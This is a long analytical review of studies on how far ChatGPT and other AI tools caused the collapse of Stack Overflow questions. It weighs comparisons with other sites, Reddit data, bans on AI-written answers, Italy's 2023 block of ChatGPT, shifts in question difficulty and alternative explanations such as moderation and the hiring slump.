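| Burtch and colleagues | Questions | Same topics a year earlier | About 15% | About 20%, within 15 weeks |
| Xue and colleagues (2026) | Questions | Within Stack Overflow | 14% | 28%, May 2023 |

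The agreement in the table is weaker support than it looks, because all three teams studied the same decline on the same site over almost the same months. They differ only in their estimates of what would have happened without ChatGPT. If something unrelated to AI had reduced activity on Stack Overflow that winter, all three would probably have attributed that drop to ChatGPT.

Declines also vary widely around the average, by topic and by user. Han and colleagues found steeper declines for programming languages that already had many questions, and Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, expected casual users to cut back more than committed ones.

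### Why Reddit did not decline

Burtch and colleagues repeated their comparison on Reddit communities that discuss the same programming topics and found no sign of a decline. They attribute this to the stronger social ties on Reddit.

The contrast helps to rule out a fall in the number of programmers or in the amount of work they had, since either would probably have reduced posting on Reddit too. But it fits two different explanations. ChatGPT may have displaced the narrow technical questions that Stack Overflow accepts but not conversation, or Stack Overflow may have been losing people for unrelated reasons, such as strict moderation. New AI tools may also have given programmers more to talk about on Reddit, which would hide any loss of ordinary questions there.

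Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested Reddit more thoroughly. They took 26 communities where people ask for practical advice on subjects such as law, tax, health and programming, and compared them with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, where a chatbot is a poor substitute for most posts. Between the six months from December 2021 to May 2022 and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The result is compatible with no change, but it rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

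They also checked whether AI-written posts were inflating the count. Using software that scores how machine-like a text is, they estimated that by 2024–25 the share of AI-written posts had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide a fall of 8.3%, the smallest that an earlier study had reported for Reddit. The software's margin of error does not entirely rule out a difference that large.

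Their most useful contribution is a test of the method, in which they ran the same analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. For the advice communities, the false effects averaged close to zero but ranged from a 12% fall to a 10% rise. A third group, communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, shows how misleading a single estimate can be. Its posts fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release, and the usual statistical test put the odds of a chance result at about 2 in 1,000. But these communities had been losing about 18% a year against the same controls for at least five years, so ChatGPT had made no visible difference.

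Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift of this kind could explain much of the disagreement between published estimates. They note that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites doesn't remove the effects of events that affected only Stack Overflow, and that comparing communities with their own past fails to control for long-running trends. The second criticism is too strong for the design that Burtch and colleagues used. If a topic loses the same percentage between autumn and winter every year, subtracting one year's change from the other's removes the trend. The criticism still applies if the decline was speeding up, or if an event in the winter of 2022–23 had no counterpart the year before.

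The Reddit result does not contradict the declines on Stack Overflow, and Ibrahim and Zaki limit their claims to Reddit. They suggest that people may take a borderline question to a chatbot rather than risk Stack Overflow's stricter rules. But their test at earlier dates would be worth repeating on Stack Overflow and its four control platforms, because it would show how often Stack Overflow moved 15% away from the others before ChatGPT existed.

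They also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25 and found that posts in the advice communities rose 24% relative to those in the hobby communities. They do not attribute this rise to ChatGPT. In the meantime, Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and started showing AI-written summaries above its search results, and either change could have affected how many people visited Reddit. Reddit therefore doesn't provide a clean comparison for the later years either.

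### How much of the fall these studies explain

The monthly question count fell from 109,120 to 969, a drop of 4.7 in natural logs. The largest effect that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report, a fall of 25%, is 0.29 in the same units. The effect estimated by comparison with other sites therefore accounts for about 6% of the total decline. The 25% covers questions and answers together, while the total covers questions alone, but using the 28% that Xue and colleagues found for questions raises the share only to 7%.

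A log scale gives equal weight to equal percentage falls, so a drop from 2,000 questions to 1,000 counts as much as a drop from 100,000 to 50,000. This is useful for explaining how the count fell below 1,000, but plain numbers are better for measuring how many questions disappeared. A quarter of 109,120 is about 27,000 questions a month, so in plain numbers the studies account for about a quarter of the total loss of about 108,000.

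The share is small mainly because the comparisons stopped early. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to around 40,000, a drop of 0.41 in logs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute a drop of 0.29 to ChatGPT, which is roughly 70% of the total, so AI appears to have caused most of the decline in the period they studied.

There is no valid comparison for estimating how much of the later fall AI caused, but this does not mean that AI did not cause it. After a fall of 25%, the count shrank by a further factor of more than 80, to 969, while AI tools became far better and more widely used. AI may well have caused nearly all of this further fall, but the evidence is timing, surveys and the lack of an equally good alternative explanation, which is weaker than a comparison with unaffected sites. One also cannot simply apply the 70% to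 the later years, because both the tools and the people still using the site had changed.

### When sites banned AI-written answers

ChatGPT's release affected most of the world at once, which leaves few places to use as a control. Bans allow further comparisons because they affect only some sites or one country. A ban on AI-written posts stops volunteers from pasting a chatbot's answers into the site, but anyone with a question can still ask ChatGPT directly. Researchers can therefore use such a ban to study whether AI-written answers attract or repel users, but not to estimate how many questions would return if the chatbots disappeared.

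By April 2023, 18 communities on the Stack Exchange network had announced bans on generative AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) matched 15 of them with 85 similar communities that had no ban. After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 13% relative to the other communities. The share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 16%. Ma and colleagues conclude that people ask more when they expect a human to reply, but that volunteers work more slowly without AI.

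Both effects were detectable only in communities outside science and technology, where questions rose by about a quarter. When Ma and colleagues used an estimator better suited to bans that start on different dates, the overall rise in questions was no longer significant, but the rise in the non-technical communities remained.

The communities are also much smaller than Stack Overflow. A typical one in the sample received about 15 questions a week, so a 13% rise means about two more questions a week. The largest weekly count was about 525, so the matched sample does not include Stack Overflow itself. Ma and colleagues' detection software classed only 3.6% of the answers posted during the study as AI-written. It would be surprising if removing so few answers led to a 13% rise in questions, unless the announcement itself attracted people.

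Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, studied the same kind of ban on the same network and found the opposite, with both questions and answers declining in number and quality. They argue that a ban removes some answers, that the human answers which partly replace them are worse on average, and that people then ask fewer questions because they expect less in return. Ma and colleagues describe the communities in that study as dominated by Stack Overflow. This may explain the difference, because the measured decline may include some questions that Stack Overflow was losing to ChatGPT regardless of the ban.

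The same difficulty is more serious for Stack Overflow's own ban. In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community for programming questions that was outside the ban. After the ban, people posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow, and its answers became longer and received more upvotes than those on AskProgramming.

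But the ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release. Burtch and colleagues also found a fall on Stack Overflow without a matching fall on Reddit, and they attributed it to ChatGPT. Almost the same contrast can therefore support either explanation, and the two events were too close together to choose between them by timing. The finding about longer answers is easier to link to the ban, since the ban applied to what people wrote. Borwankar and colleagues support it with an experiment in which 440 participants responded to an imagined scenario.

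None of these studies observed full compliance with the bans. Liu searched 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow, for 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, answers containing these words were about 14% more common than the earlier trend predicted. For 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words, the increase never exceeded about 7%. This suggests that people kept posting AI-written text while many of the sites had rules against it. But Liu had no record of which sites had a rule, so the data cannot show whether the rules worked.

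### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. The block is a better experiment than gradual adoption because programmers in Italy did not choose to lose access, while those in neighbouring countries kept it. When people choose whether to use a tool, the users may differ from the non-users in skill or motivation.

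Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, note that GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots still worked in Italy during the block, and that guides to bypassing it soon appeared online. They also found tentative evidence that VPN use rose in Italy. Any estimate based on the block therefore measures the effect of partly losing access to one product.

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT and the four after. Experienced Italian developers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced Italian developers became about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two working days after the block, and the quality of their work also rose. One explanation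 is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT answers that they could not tell were wrong.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion over a longer period. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, the four weeks of the block and four weeks afterward. When Italian developers lost access to ChatGPT, their coding output fell by 6.4% relative to the other countries. The study also found that beginners had gained the most from ChatGPT. Both results could be right if beginners did better for a few days and worse over a month, but eight working days are too few to tell.

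When access to ChatGPT returned, Italian developers' public exchanges on GitHub, such as reviews, discussions and bug reports, rose by 9.6%. ChatGPT seems to have complemented public conversation among programmers on GitHub but replaced it on Stack Overflow. Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a project may have more to say about it and fewer questions to ask on Stack Overflow.

Both studies measure work on GitHub. Counting the questions that people in Italy posted on Stack Overflow during April 2023 would test source substitution more directly. Suppose ChatGPT had reduced those questions by 25%. If everyone lost access and went back to their old habits, the number would have risen by a third. If half of the lost questions were still not posted because people used a VPN or another chatbot, it would have risen by only about a sixth. An even smaller rise would not rule out substitution,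 since some programmers may have put off their questions until ChatGPT came back.

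## Which questions and which people leave

The comparisons with other sites stop in May 2023, but researchers can still test later data by comparing groups of questions or users within a single site, which requires no unaffected site. If AI causes the decline, questions should disappear fastest where AI answers best and among people who have adopted it. General boredom with Stack Overflow would instead reduce easy and difficult questions alike.

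Other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, people don't need to ask basic questions that the archive already answers. Researchers therefore have to show that the mix of questions changed when AI arrived and not years earlier.

### Easy and difficult questions

Han and colleagues ran the longest version of this test, on more than two million questions posted between November 2020 and November 2025. To measure difficulty, they sampled 30 questions a day about Python, the most common language on the site, and had a language model grade all 54,600 as basic, intermediate or advanced. For example, basic questions about OpenAI's programming interface tended to involve file formats or setting up software, while advanced ones involved newer frameworks for building on language models.

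| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Estimated change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | −97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | −86% |

The shares come from Han and colleagues. They don't add up to exactly 100%, probably because some are averages over many weeks and others come from a single week. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes Python questions fell at the same rate as questions across the whole site, which dropped from 109,120 in November 2022 to about 4,200 in December 2025.

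Advanced questions more than tripled as a share of all questions, but their number probably fell by more than four fifths. Their number would have held steady if the total had fallen by only 72%.

The shares are still useful for the test because the ratio between two groups does not depend on the total. The ratio of basic to advanced questions fell from about 2.2:1 before ChatGPT to about 1:8 afterward, an 18-fold change. A cause that reduced all questions by the same proportion would not have changed the ratio.

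Han and colleagues checked the timing with a Chow test, which fits one straight line to the whole period, then separate lines before and after a chosen date, and tests whether the separate lines fit better than chance would explain. All three shares changed slope around ChatGPT's release. Han and colleagues also used interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the later data depart from it. Neither method can show why a trend changed, because both would also pick up the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time.

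The grading is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Four trained people graded 324 questions by hand, and Han and colleagues checked the model against the 124 on which all four agreed. The check therefore leaves out the borderline questions, which were the majority. A different language model gave similar results, but both models could tend to grade questions about unfamiliar new software as advanced.

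The sample is also thin at the end of the period. Python accounted for roughly a sixth of the site's questions over the five years. At that rate, the site was receiving only about 20 Python questions a day by December 2025, fewer than the 30 that the design requires. The final shares may therefore be based on samples with repeated or missing questions.

A mechanical measure shows a much smaller change in the same direction. Cyclomatic complexity counts the decision points in code, such as conditions and loops. Across 13 languages, the code in questions was about 4.9% more complex than the earlier trend predicted. The two measures are unlikely to match, since a hard question can contain very simple code, but the gap between 4.9% and a tripling is a reason not to take the graded shares too literally.

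### Earlier evidence on difficulty

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) covers six million posts up to May 2023 and uses the same months a year earlier as its control. Questions averaged about 39 lines before ChatGPT's release and about 43.5 lines six months after it. Their code also grew longer. Longer questions may be harder, but people may also have used ChatGPT to write them.

The study also estimated the difficulty of questions, using a classifier trained on LeetCode programming puzzles, which are labelled easy, medium or hard. The share of easy questions fell and the share of medium ones rose, with no clear change in the share of hard ones. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of intermediate questions also fell and the share of advanced ones rose.

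Part of this difference probably comes from the periods studied, because the chatbots of early 2023 could handle simple problems and later models could also handle many intermediate ones. The difficulty scales differ too. A LeetCode puzzle is hard because of its algorithm, while a Stack Overflow question may be hard because two pieces of software don't work together. The classifier did very well on puzzles it had not seen in training, but that doesn't show it can judge how hard real questions are.

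Neha Sharma and Simin Li sorted questions by novelty instead of grading them. Their working paper, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, covers 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month.

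The number of novel questions rose while the number of other questions fell, which is better evidence of selective substitution than a change in shares. The definition of "novel" is loose, though, since a routine question can combine two tags that nobody had combined before. The growth also didn't last. By September 2026 the whole site received 969 questions a month, fewer than the 2023 increase in novel questions.

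Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at the votes that posts received in their first five weeks and found no change in the share with negative scores. If ChatGPT had mainly removed careless or useless questions, that share should have dropped. A beginner's question can be easy to answer but still clear and useful to thousands of later readers, and such questions seem to have declined along with the rest.

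Users' accounts are consistent with the shift in difficulty. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 users. Participants relied on AI for convenience but still went to communities when their questions were complex or ambiguous, or when they needed an answer they could trust.

### Topics on which AI had much to learn

Language models learn from existing text, so they should do best on topics with many public questions and answers. Han and colleagues sorted Python questions into 50 topics and found that the ten topics most common before ChatGPT's release lost share afterward, while the ten rarest gained share.

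This shift is unlikely to come just from picking topics that were unusually rare in one period, which tend to be less rare in the next even without AI. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on data from 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift. New technology is harder to rule out as an explanation. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface was rare before ChatGPT and grew almost 19-fold as a share of questions, presumably because many people had started using the product.

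Han and colleagues also conclude that the loss of easy questions came almost entirely from data-rich topics, but their figures support this less well. The share of basic questions fell faster than before in both groups, by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week among questions with data-rich tags and 0.11 points among those with data-scarce tags. Over three years, the extra declines add up to nearly the same amount, about 20 points and 17 points.

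The conclusion depends on only the larger figure being statistically significant. But the data-scarce tags made up about 0.2% of all tags in use. With 210 graded questions a week and at most five tags on each, only about two data-scarce tags a week would have appeared in the sample at first. An estimate from so few questions was very unlikely to be significant, whatever the true effect was. The evidence is compatible with easy questions disappearing at the same rate everywhere.

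Comparisons between programming languages are more convincing. Han and colleagues found that questions declined for all 30 languages they followed, and declined faster for those that had more questions before ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found much the same by spring 2023, using the number of GitHub projects in each language as their measure of data. Across 69 tags, those with more projects tended to have larger falls in posts (a correlation of −0.45). Python and JavaScript had some of the largest falls.

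A correlation of −0.45 means that the number of projects accounts for about a fifth of the variation between languages. Han and colleagues' figure is 23%, so most of the variation has other sources. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear relationship between this variation and programmers' salaries in each language.

Part of the GitHub correlation may also come from the units. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured each language's fall against its usual week-to-week variation, which is larger in percentage terms for small languages, so the same percentage fall looks smaller for them. A separate difference-in-differences comparison of popular and less popular languages gave the same result, which suggests the units aren't the whole explanation.

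How easily a chatbot can answer a question also depends on whether it has access to the systems involved, not just on the amount of public data. Burtch and colleagues found large falls for Python, CSS and SQL, but little change for Spring, a framework for business software, or for cloud services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. Many of those questions concern a company's own systems, which a model could not have seen in training. In early 2023, a chatbot's only information about those systems was what the user typed in. Coding agents can read the project's files, so one would expect AI to have become better able to answer these questions since then.

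People don't always stop asking each other questions when AI can answer them. Koonchanok (2026), in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, studied Reddit communities for the SAT, the US college admissions exam. Requests for explanations did not drop when ChatGPT came out, even though exam questions have definite answers and plenty of practice material online, which should make it easy for AI to replace help from other students. Requests for advice on study strategy grew faster than before. As with the other Reddit communities, students may go there partly for the company of people in the same position.

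### ChatGPT users and non-users

The second half of the test concerns adoption, and the evidence for it is thinner. The best evidence still comes from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found a gap of 0.8 percentage points in weekly contributions between ChatGPT users and similar non-users in the 2023 developer survey, a relative difference of only 2.7%.

The survey missed many people who had left the site, so it could miss a large loss of contributors. Suppose 1,000 programmers take up ChatGPT, 300 of whom had been contributing weekly. A fifth of the programmers, including 60 of the weekly contributors, then stop using Stack Overflow and never see the survey. Of the 800 who remain, 240 contribute weekly, which is still 30%. If non-users contribute at the same rate, the survey would show no difference between them and ChatGPT users, even though ChatGPT had led a fifth of the contributors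 who adopted it to leave.

The respondents were unusually active users. About 75% had contributed to the site at least once, and 42% visited it daily. The survey question was also too coarse to detect people who cut back without stopping, since someone who went from five posts a week to one would still count as a weekly contributor.

These faults probably make the estimate too low, although some programmers may have tried ChatGPT because they already disliked Stack Overflow. The survey result is consistent with source substitution but is weak evidence for it.

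### Newcomers, casual users and experts

Researchers disagree about which people left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose soon after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the smallest decline among first-time posters. Relative to the control sites, their posts fell by 8%, compared with about 22% for people with 1 to 100 earlier posts and about 15% for those with more than 100.

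One study defines a new user as a first-time poster, and the other as someone with a new account. The first definition includes someone who registered in 2014 to save a useful answer and first posted in 2023, but excludes someone who registered last month and has since asked five questions. The second definition does the reverse. Both results would be right if repeat posters with new accounts left while first-time posters with old accounts kept coming.

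Burtch and colleagues looked only at people asking questions, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also included answers, which experienced users write more often. Among those users, answers fell more than questions.

The studies also use different controls. Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with its own activity a year earlier, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with the two mathematics sites and the Russian-language site. If students had also begun taking simple mathematics problems to ChatGPT, the mathematics sites would have lost newcomers too, and the fall among newcomers on Stack Overflow would look smaller than it was.

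Quinn and Gutt add a third definition, based on how often people had asked questions before. Casual users asked about 18.2% fewer questions, and those they still asked became more complex and more novel. More committed users cut back less, and their questions did not change in either respect. In an article by their employer, Rotterdam School of Management (2025), the researchers suggest that casual users take their easier questions to ChatGPT and their harder ones to people. This links the two halves of the test, because the users who cut back most also seem to have kept asking people their difficult questions.

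In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' grouping, casual users in this sense overlap more with people who had posted a few times before than with first-time posters. The results are consistent if people still post once but are less likely to come back.

A study of seven Stack Exchange communities from 2016 to 2025 supports this. Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University, who published it in August 2026, measured how many newcomers were still active a year after they arrived. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes the results.

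| Communities | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | −48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | −24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | −26% |

The share of people asking for the first time fell about equally in all three groups, so the code-heavy sites differ mainly in how few newcomers return. The share of their most active members who stayed fell from 57.7% to 54.1%, which may be due to chance. The number of regulars still shrank because too few newcomers stayed to replace those lost to normal turnover. In Data Science, the connected core of users who answer one another shrank from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024.

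Du and colleagues argue that retention fell more in subjects whose knowledge is easier to put into a form that a machine can produce and a user can check. The falls follow that order in percentage points: 5.5 for the code-heavy sites, 3.0 for the science sites, and 1.8 for Cooking and Travel. In relative terms, however, Cooking and Travel lost slightly more than the science sites. The data therefore support a difference between the code-heavy sites and the rest, but not a steady gradient across all three groups.

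The fall of nearly half includes the effect of whatever reduced retention on all sites. Measured against Cooking and Travel as controls, retention on the code-heavy sites fell by about 29%. That estimate could be too low, because chatbots also suggest recipes and itineraries and may have reduced retention on the control sites too. It is also weak because it relies on only two small sites for comparison.

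Experts seem to have left later. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* reports on a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 contributors to Stack Overflow over 17 months. Less established users tended to leave first, but departures of high-reputation users then sped up, which narrowed the gap between the groups. A study that ended early would miss much of this later loss of experts.

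Ching thinks experts leave because they lose interest once anyone can produce an answer that looks like theirs. Records of who left cannot confirm a motive. A simpler possibility is that volunteers need questions to answer, and most had gone. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly suggest that answering brings less recognition on a site with fewer users. In either case, AI would drive experts away even if it never answered a question of their own.

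*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) separates people who mostly ask from people who mostly answer. It classes people as consumers if at least 80% of their posts in the year before ChatGPT were questions, and as producers if at least 80% were answers. The comparison covers only people with ten or more posts, which leaves out about 95% of users. After ChatGPT's release, consumers asked fewer questions but wrote more answers on average, while producers wrote fewer answers. Consumers' answers also became more similar to an OpenAI model's answers to the same questions, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

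Kim and colleagues suggest that AI enabled some consumers to start answering, but in their data only 611 consumers began to answer after the release, while 4,506 stopped. The number of consumers writing any answers fell by more than half, from 7,308 to 3,413. Those who answered in both periods wrote almost exactly as much as before. The average rose largely because people who answered rarely had dropped out.

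The way Kim and colleagues grouped people creates a further problem. Someone who mostly asked questions in one year will tend to have a more ordinary mix of activity the next, with or without AI. The year used for sorting ended on the day ChatGPT came out, so this drift would begin on the same date as any effect of ChatGPT. They tried other cut-offs for the groups, but repeating the whole analysis at an earlier date would be a better check.

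None of these groups corresponds to a kind of worker, which limits their use as an early indicator of AI substitution. A new account may belong to a student or to a senior programmer learning a second programming language, and a reputation score measures help given to strangers. A fall among newcomers on Stack Overflow is therefore not evidence of a fall in junior jobs, even though both would be consistent with AI taking over simple work first.

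### The former control sites

By 2024 del Rio-Chanona and colleagues no longer considered the mathematics, Russian and Chinese sites valid controls, because their users now had capable AI too. That change makes the sites useful for a second test of the hypothesis.

If AI drives the decline, activity on each site should start to fall when AI becomes good at its subject or available to its users. It should fall first on Stack Overflow, then on Mathematics as models improve, and last on MathOverflow, where the problems are harder. On the Russian-language Stack Overflow, the timing should instead depend on when programmers in Russia get easy access to a capable model. A general turn away from question sites would not produce this order.

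The closest published evidence comes from the science sites that Du and colleagues studied, where questions are full of formulas and derivations. By their count, activity on Statistics, Physics and Chemistry fell by 30% to 50% from its 2020 peak, compared with around 80% on the code-heavy sites. This fits the idea that AI affected programming first and most. But the losses on the science sites are no larger than those on Cooking and Travel, where activity fell by about 40% even though AI's progress in mathematics should make no difference there.

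A fall measured from 2020 also doesn't show when the decline sped up, which the test depends on. The Data Explorer holds the monthly counts for Mathematics, MathOverflow and the Russian-language site, so anyone can find when each trend changed and compare it with the release of models that could do the work. The case for AI as the main cause would be weaker if Mathematics turned down with Stack Overflow in December 2022, when ChatGPT still failed at advanced school exams. It would be stronger if Mathematics held up through 2023 and fell only as the models improved.

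## Other explanations for the decline

Stack Overflow received 2.18 million questions in 2016 and 1.34 million in 2022, a drop of nearly 40% that happened almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. Something other than chatbots caused that decline, and it may have continued after 2022. Such a cause is a confounder, meaning that its effect on later activity could be mistaken for the effect of AI.

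### Extending the old trend

The yearly totals that PPC Land published allow a rough estimate of how many questions the site would have received in 2025 if only the older causes had reduced the count. It actually received 0.11 million.

| Trend extended from 2022 | Change per year | Projected questions in 2025 | Actual as a share of projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | −7.9% | 1.05 million | 10% |
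| 2019–2022 | −8.7% | 1.02 million | 11% |
| 2020–2022 | −15.1% | 0.82 million | 13% |
| 2020–2022, as a fixed number | −259,000 questions | 0.56 million | 20% |

If the old trend had continued, the number of questions would have fallen by 0.29 to 0.52 million by 2025, based on the two main projections, which start from 2016 and 2020. That is 24% to 42% of the actual decline of 1.23 million.

The decline was not speeding up when ChatGPT arrived. hopeseekr's *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats* lists the number of questions for every month since 2008. Questions fell 11% in the year to November 2021, 7% in the year to November 2022, and 53% the year after.

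These projections show that something changed around the end of 2022, but they can't identify the cause. They assume that the older causes would have continued at the same pace, so any new cause that began that winter would widen the gap just as AI would. Drift can also be large without any new event. Before ChatGPT, posts in the Reddit curiosity communities that Ibrahim and Zaki followed fell 43% relative to posts in the hobby communities between two periods three years apart. When Ibrahim and Zaki tried to correct for earlier drift between two other types of community, the results were either still biased or too noisy to use.

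A downward drift of 43% would leave 57% of the questions, but the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell to 8% of its 2022 total. Any other cause of the steep decline would therefore have to fit the timing and have a very large effect.

### An archive that already had the answers

If programmers stopped asking questions because the archive already covered their problems, the number of questions should decline slowly. Questions about common problems in established languages should decline first, while new technology keeps raising questions that nobody has answered.

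The years before 2022 fit this explanation fairly well. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) describes newcomers who complained that no easy questions were left to answer and that fast, experienced users answered the rest first. Bill Karwin, a long-time contributor, objects in the comments under hopeseekr's figures that a full archive should have led moderators to close a much larger share of questions as duplicates, and that this share rose too little to explain the decline. His objection is weakened by the fact that people who find an old answer don't post a duplicate question.

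The archive grew too slowly to explain the steep decline. Questions posted in 2023 added less than 4% to a collection of more than 20 million, yet the yearly number of new questions fell by 41%. Han and colleagues also found that the trend in the share of basic questions changed around ChatGPT's release, whereas a growing archive would have reduced that share at a similar pace before and after. The archive probably contributed to the later fall mainly as training text for the models.

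### Closed questions and hostile comments

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the start of the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing questions faster and more often. March 2014 was the busiest month, but the yearly number of questions peaked in 2016 and stayed above two million through 2017, so stricter moderation did not quickly reduce it.

Closing questions should reduce the question count slowly. A closed question still counts unless someone deletes it, so closure works mostly by discouraging people from asking again. Newcomers should be the most affected, whatever programming language they ask about.

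Stack Overflow (2018) acknowledged on its blog that too many people experienced the site as "a hostile or elitist place", especially new programmers, women and people of color, and that it had put almost no resources into work on inclusion. The post is based on what users had told the company and gives no figures for how many people stayed away.

Older figures on participation are hard to interpret. Motherboard reported that the Slovak researchers Ivan Srba and Maria Bielikova had found that the share of active users fell from 15% to 5% years before ChatGPT. They defined active users as those who averaged at least one question and one answer a month. But old accounts accumulate on any site, so the share can fall even while the number of active users grows.

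Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, tested how much a friendlier reception matters by giving anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions between June and October 2022 and following 22,856 askers. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those who received an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others, a relative increase of 6.3%. A second upvote had no further effect, and first-time posters responded no differently from experienced users. By twelve weeks the effect on asking had faded.

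The experiment suggests that a slightly warmer welcome for everyone, such as an upvote, would have raised the count by a few percent, far less than the fall of more than 90%. It doesn't measure the damage from hostility, because having a question closed may hurt more than an upvote helps.

Moderation didn't become much harsher in December 2022 either, but people who disliked the site now had somewhere else to go. Hopeseekr, a top 1% contributor, asked one question in 2024, saw it closed almost immediately and stopped taking part.

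The decline cannot be divided neatly between AI and moderation if some users left only because of the two together. Suppose 30 of every 100 askers left because the moderators were unfriendly and a chatbot was available, but would have stayed if either cause had been absent. An analyst could correctly attribute the whole loss to AI or the whole loss to moderation, so the two shares would add up to 200%.

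### The pandemic peak and the hiring slump

When the pandemic sent programmers home in 2020, they could no longer ask a colleague at the next desk for help. Hopeseekr's figures show that monthly questions rose from about 142,000 in February to 182,000 in May, then fell to 132,000 by November, below the 145,000 of November 2019.

The pandemic bump in activity had ended two years before ChatGPT's release. The bump makes 2020 a poor starting point for a trend, because the 15% yearly decline from that year includes the return to normal. Starting from 2019 gives a yearly decline of 8.7%, close to the longer-run rate.

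The slump in technology hiring came later, in 2022 and 2023, so its timing fits the decline better. There would be fewer questions if fewer people worked as programmers, or if fewer learned to program because jobs looked scarce. If the slump caused the decline, we would expect questions to fall gradually, and on other programming forums too.

The number of questions fell by only 1.5% between June and November 2022, as the employment slump began, and then by more than half in a year. Employment alone could explain this only if more than half of the site's askers had stopped programming. A slump that mainly reduced the number of beginners, who ask a lot, could have a somewhat larger effect, but probably not one this large. Burtch and colleagues also found no matching decline in Reddit's programming communities.

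The slump is a more serious confounder for claims about jobs, because it could have greatly reduced hiring in the same months that AI greatly reduced the number of questions posted.

Stack Overflow's layoffs in October 2023 cannot show that the company was in trouble before the AI trend, because ChatGPT had already been out for almost eleven months. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* nevertheless cites the layoffs, which cut 28% of the staff, as evidence of earlier trouble.

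### Discord, GitHub, Reddit and video

Programmers may also have kept asking other people for help, but not on Stack Overflow. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that around 2020 they began joining groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed. One of its readers blamed the site's failure to offer video answers, which younger programmers often prefer, but neither account includes figures.

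GitHub added a forum, Discussions, at about the same time. *GitHub Discussions* (2021) examined its early use and found a positive tone more often there than in Stack Overflow threads. When GitHub announced the feature, some programmers on Hacker News expected it to draw questions away from Stack Overflow. Others replied that the two served different purposes, since Stack Overflow is "literally antidiscussion".

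Users moving to forums and chat groups run by software projects would cause a steady decline from about 2020, mostly in the topics those projects cover. This probably contributed to the slow decline, but it could explain the steep decline only if huge numbers of people had moved within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

Outsiders can count posts on Reddit, and the counts show no such influx. Ibrahim and Zaki's estimate for its advice communities is consistent with a rise of at most about 14% relative to the hobby ones. That is an average over 26 communities, most of them unrelated to programming, so it could hide a move to one or two of them. Discord and Telegram groups are harder to check because they leave no comparable public record.

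Questions that move from Stack Overflow to Discord still need a person to answer them. If many did move, the decline in Stack Overflow questions would overstate even source substitution.

### Search engines and traffic figures

In the summer of 2023, charts circulated that seemed to show Stack Overflow losing 35% or 50% of its traffic. Stack Overflow replied that a change to its analytics cookie in May 2022, followed by a new version of Google Analytics in September, had reduced the number of visits recorded. It put the true decline at about 5% compared with the 2022 average. In April 2023 the drop was about 14%, which the company attributed to programmers trying OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4.

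These measurement changes could not have affected the question count, which comes from the site's own database. One reader pointed this out in a comment on the company's post and said that questions, answers and votes had fallen far more than 5%.

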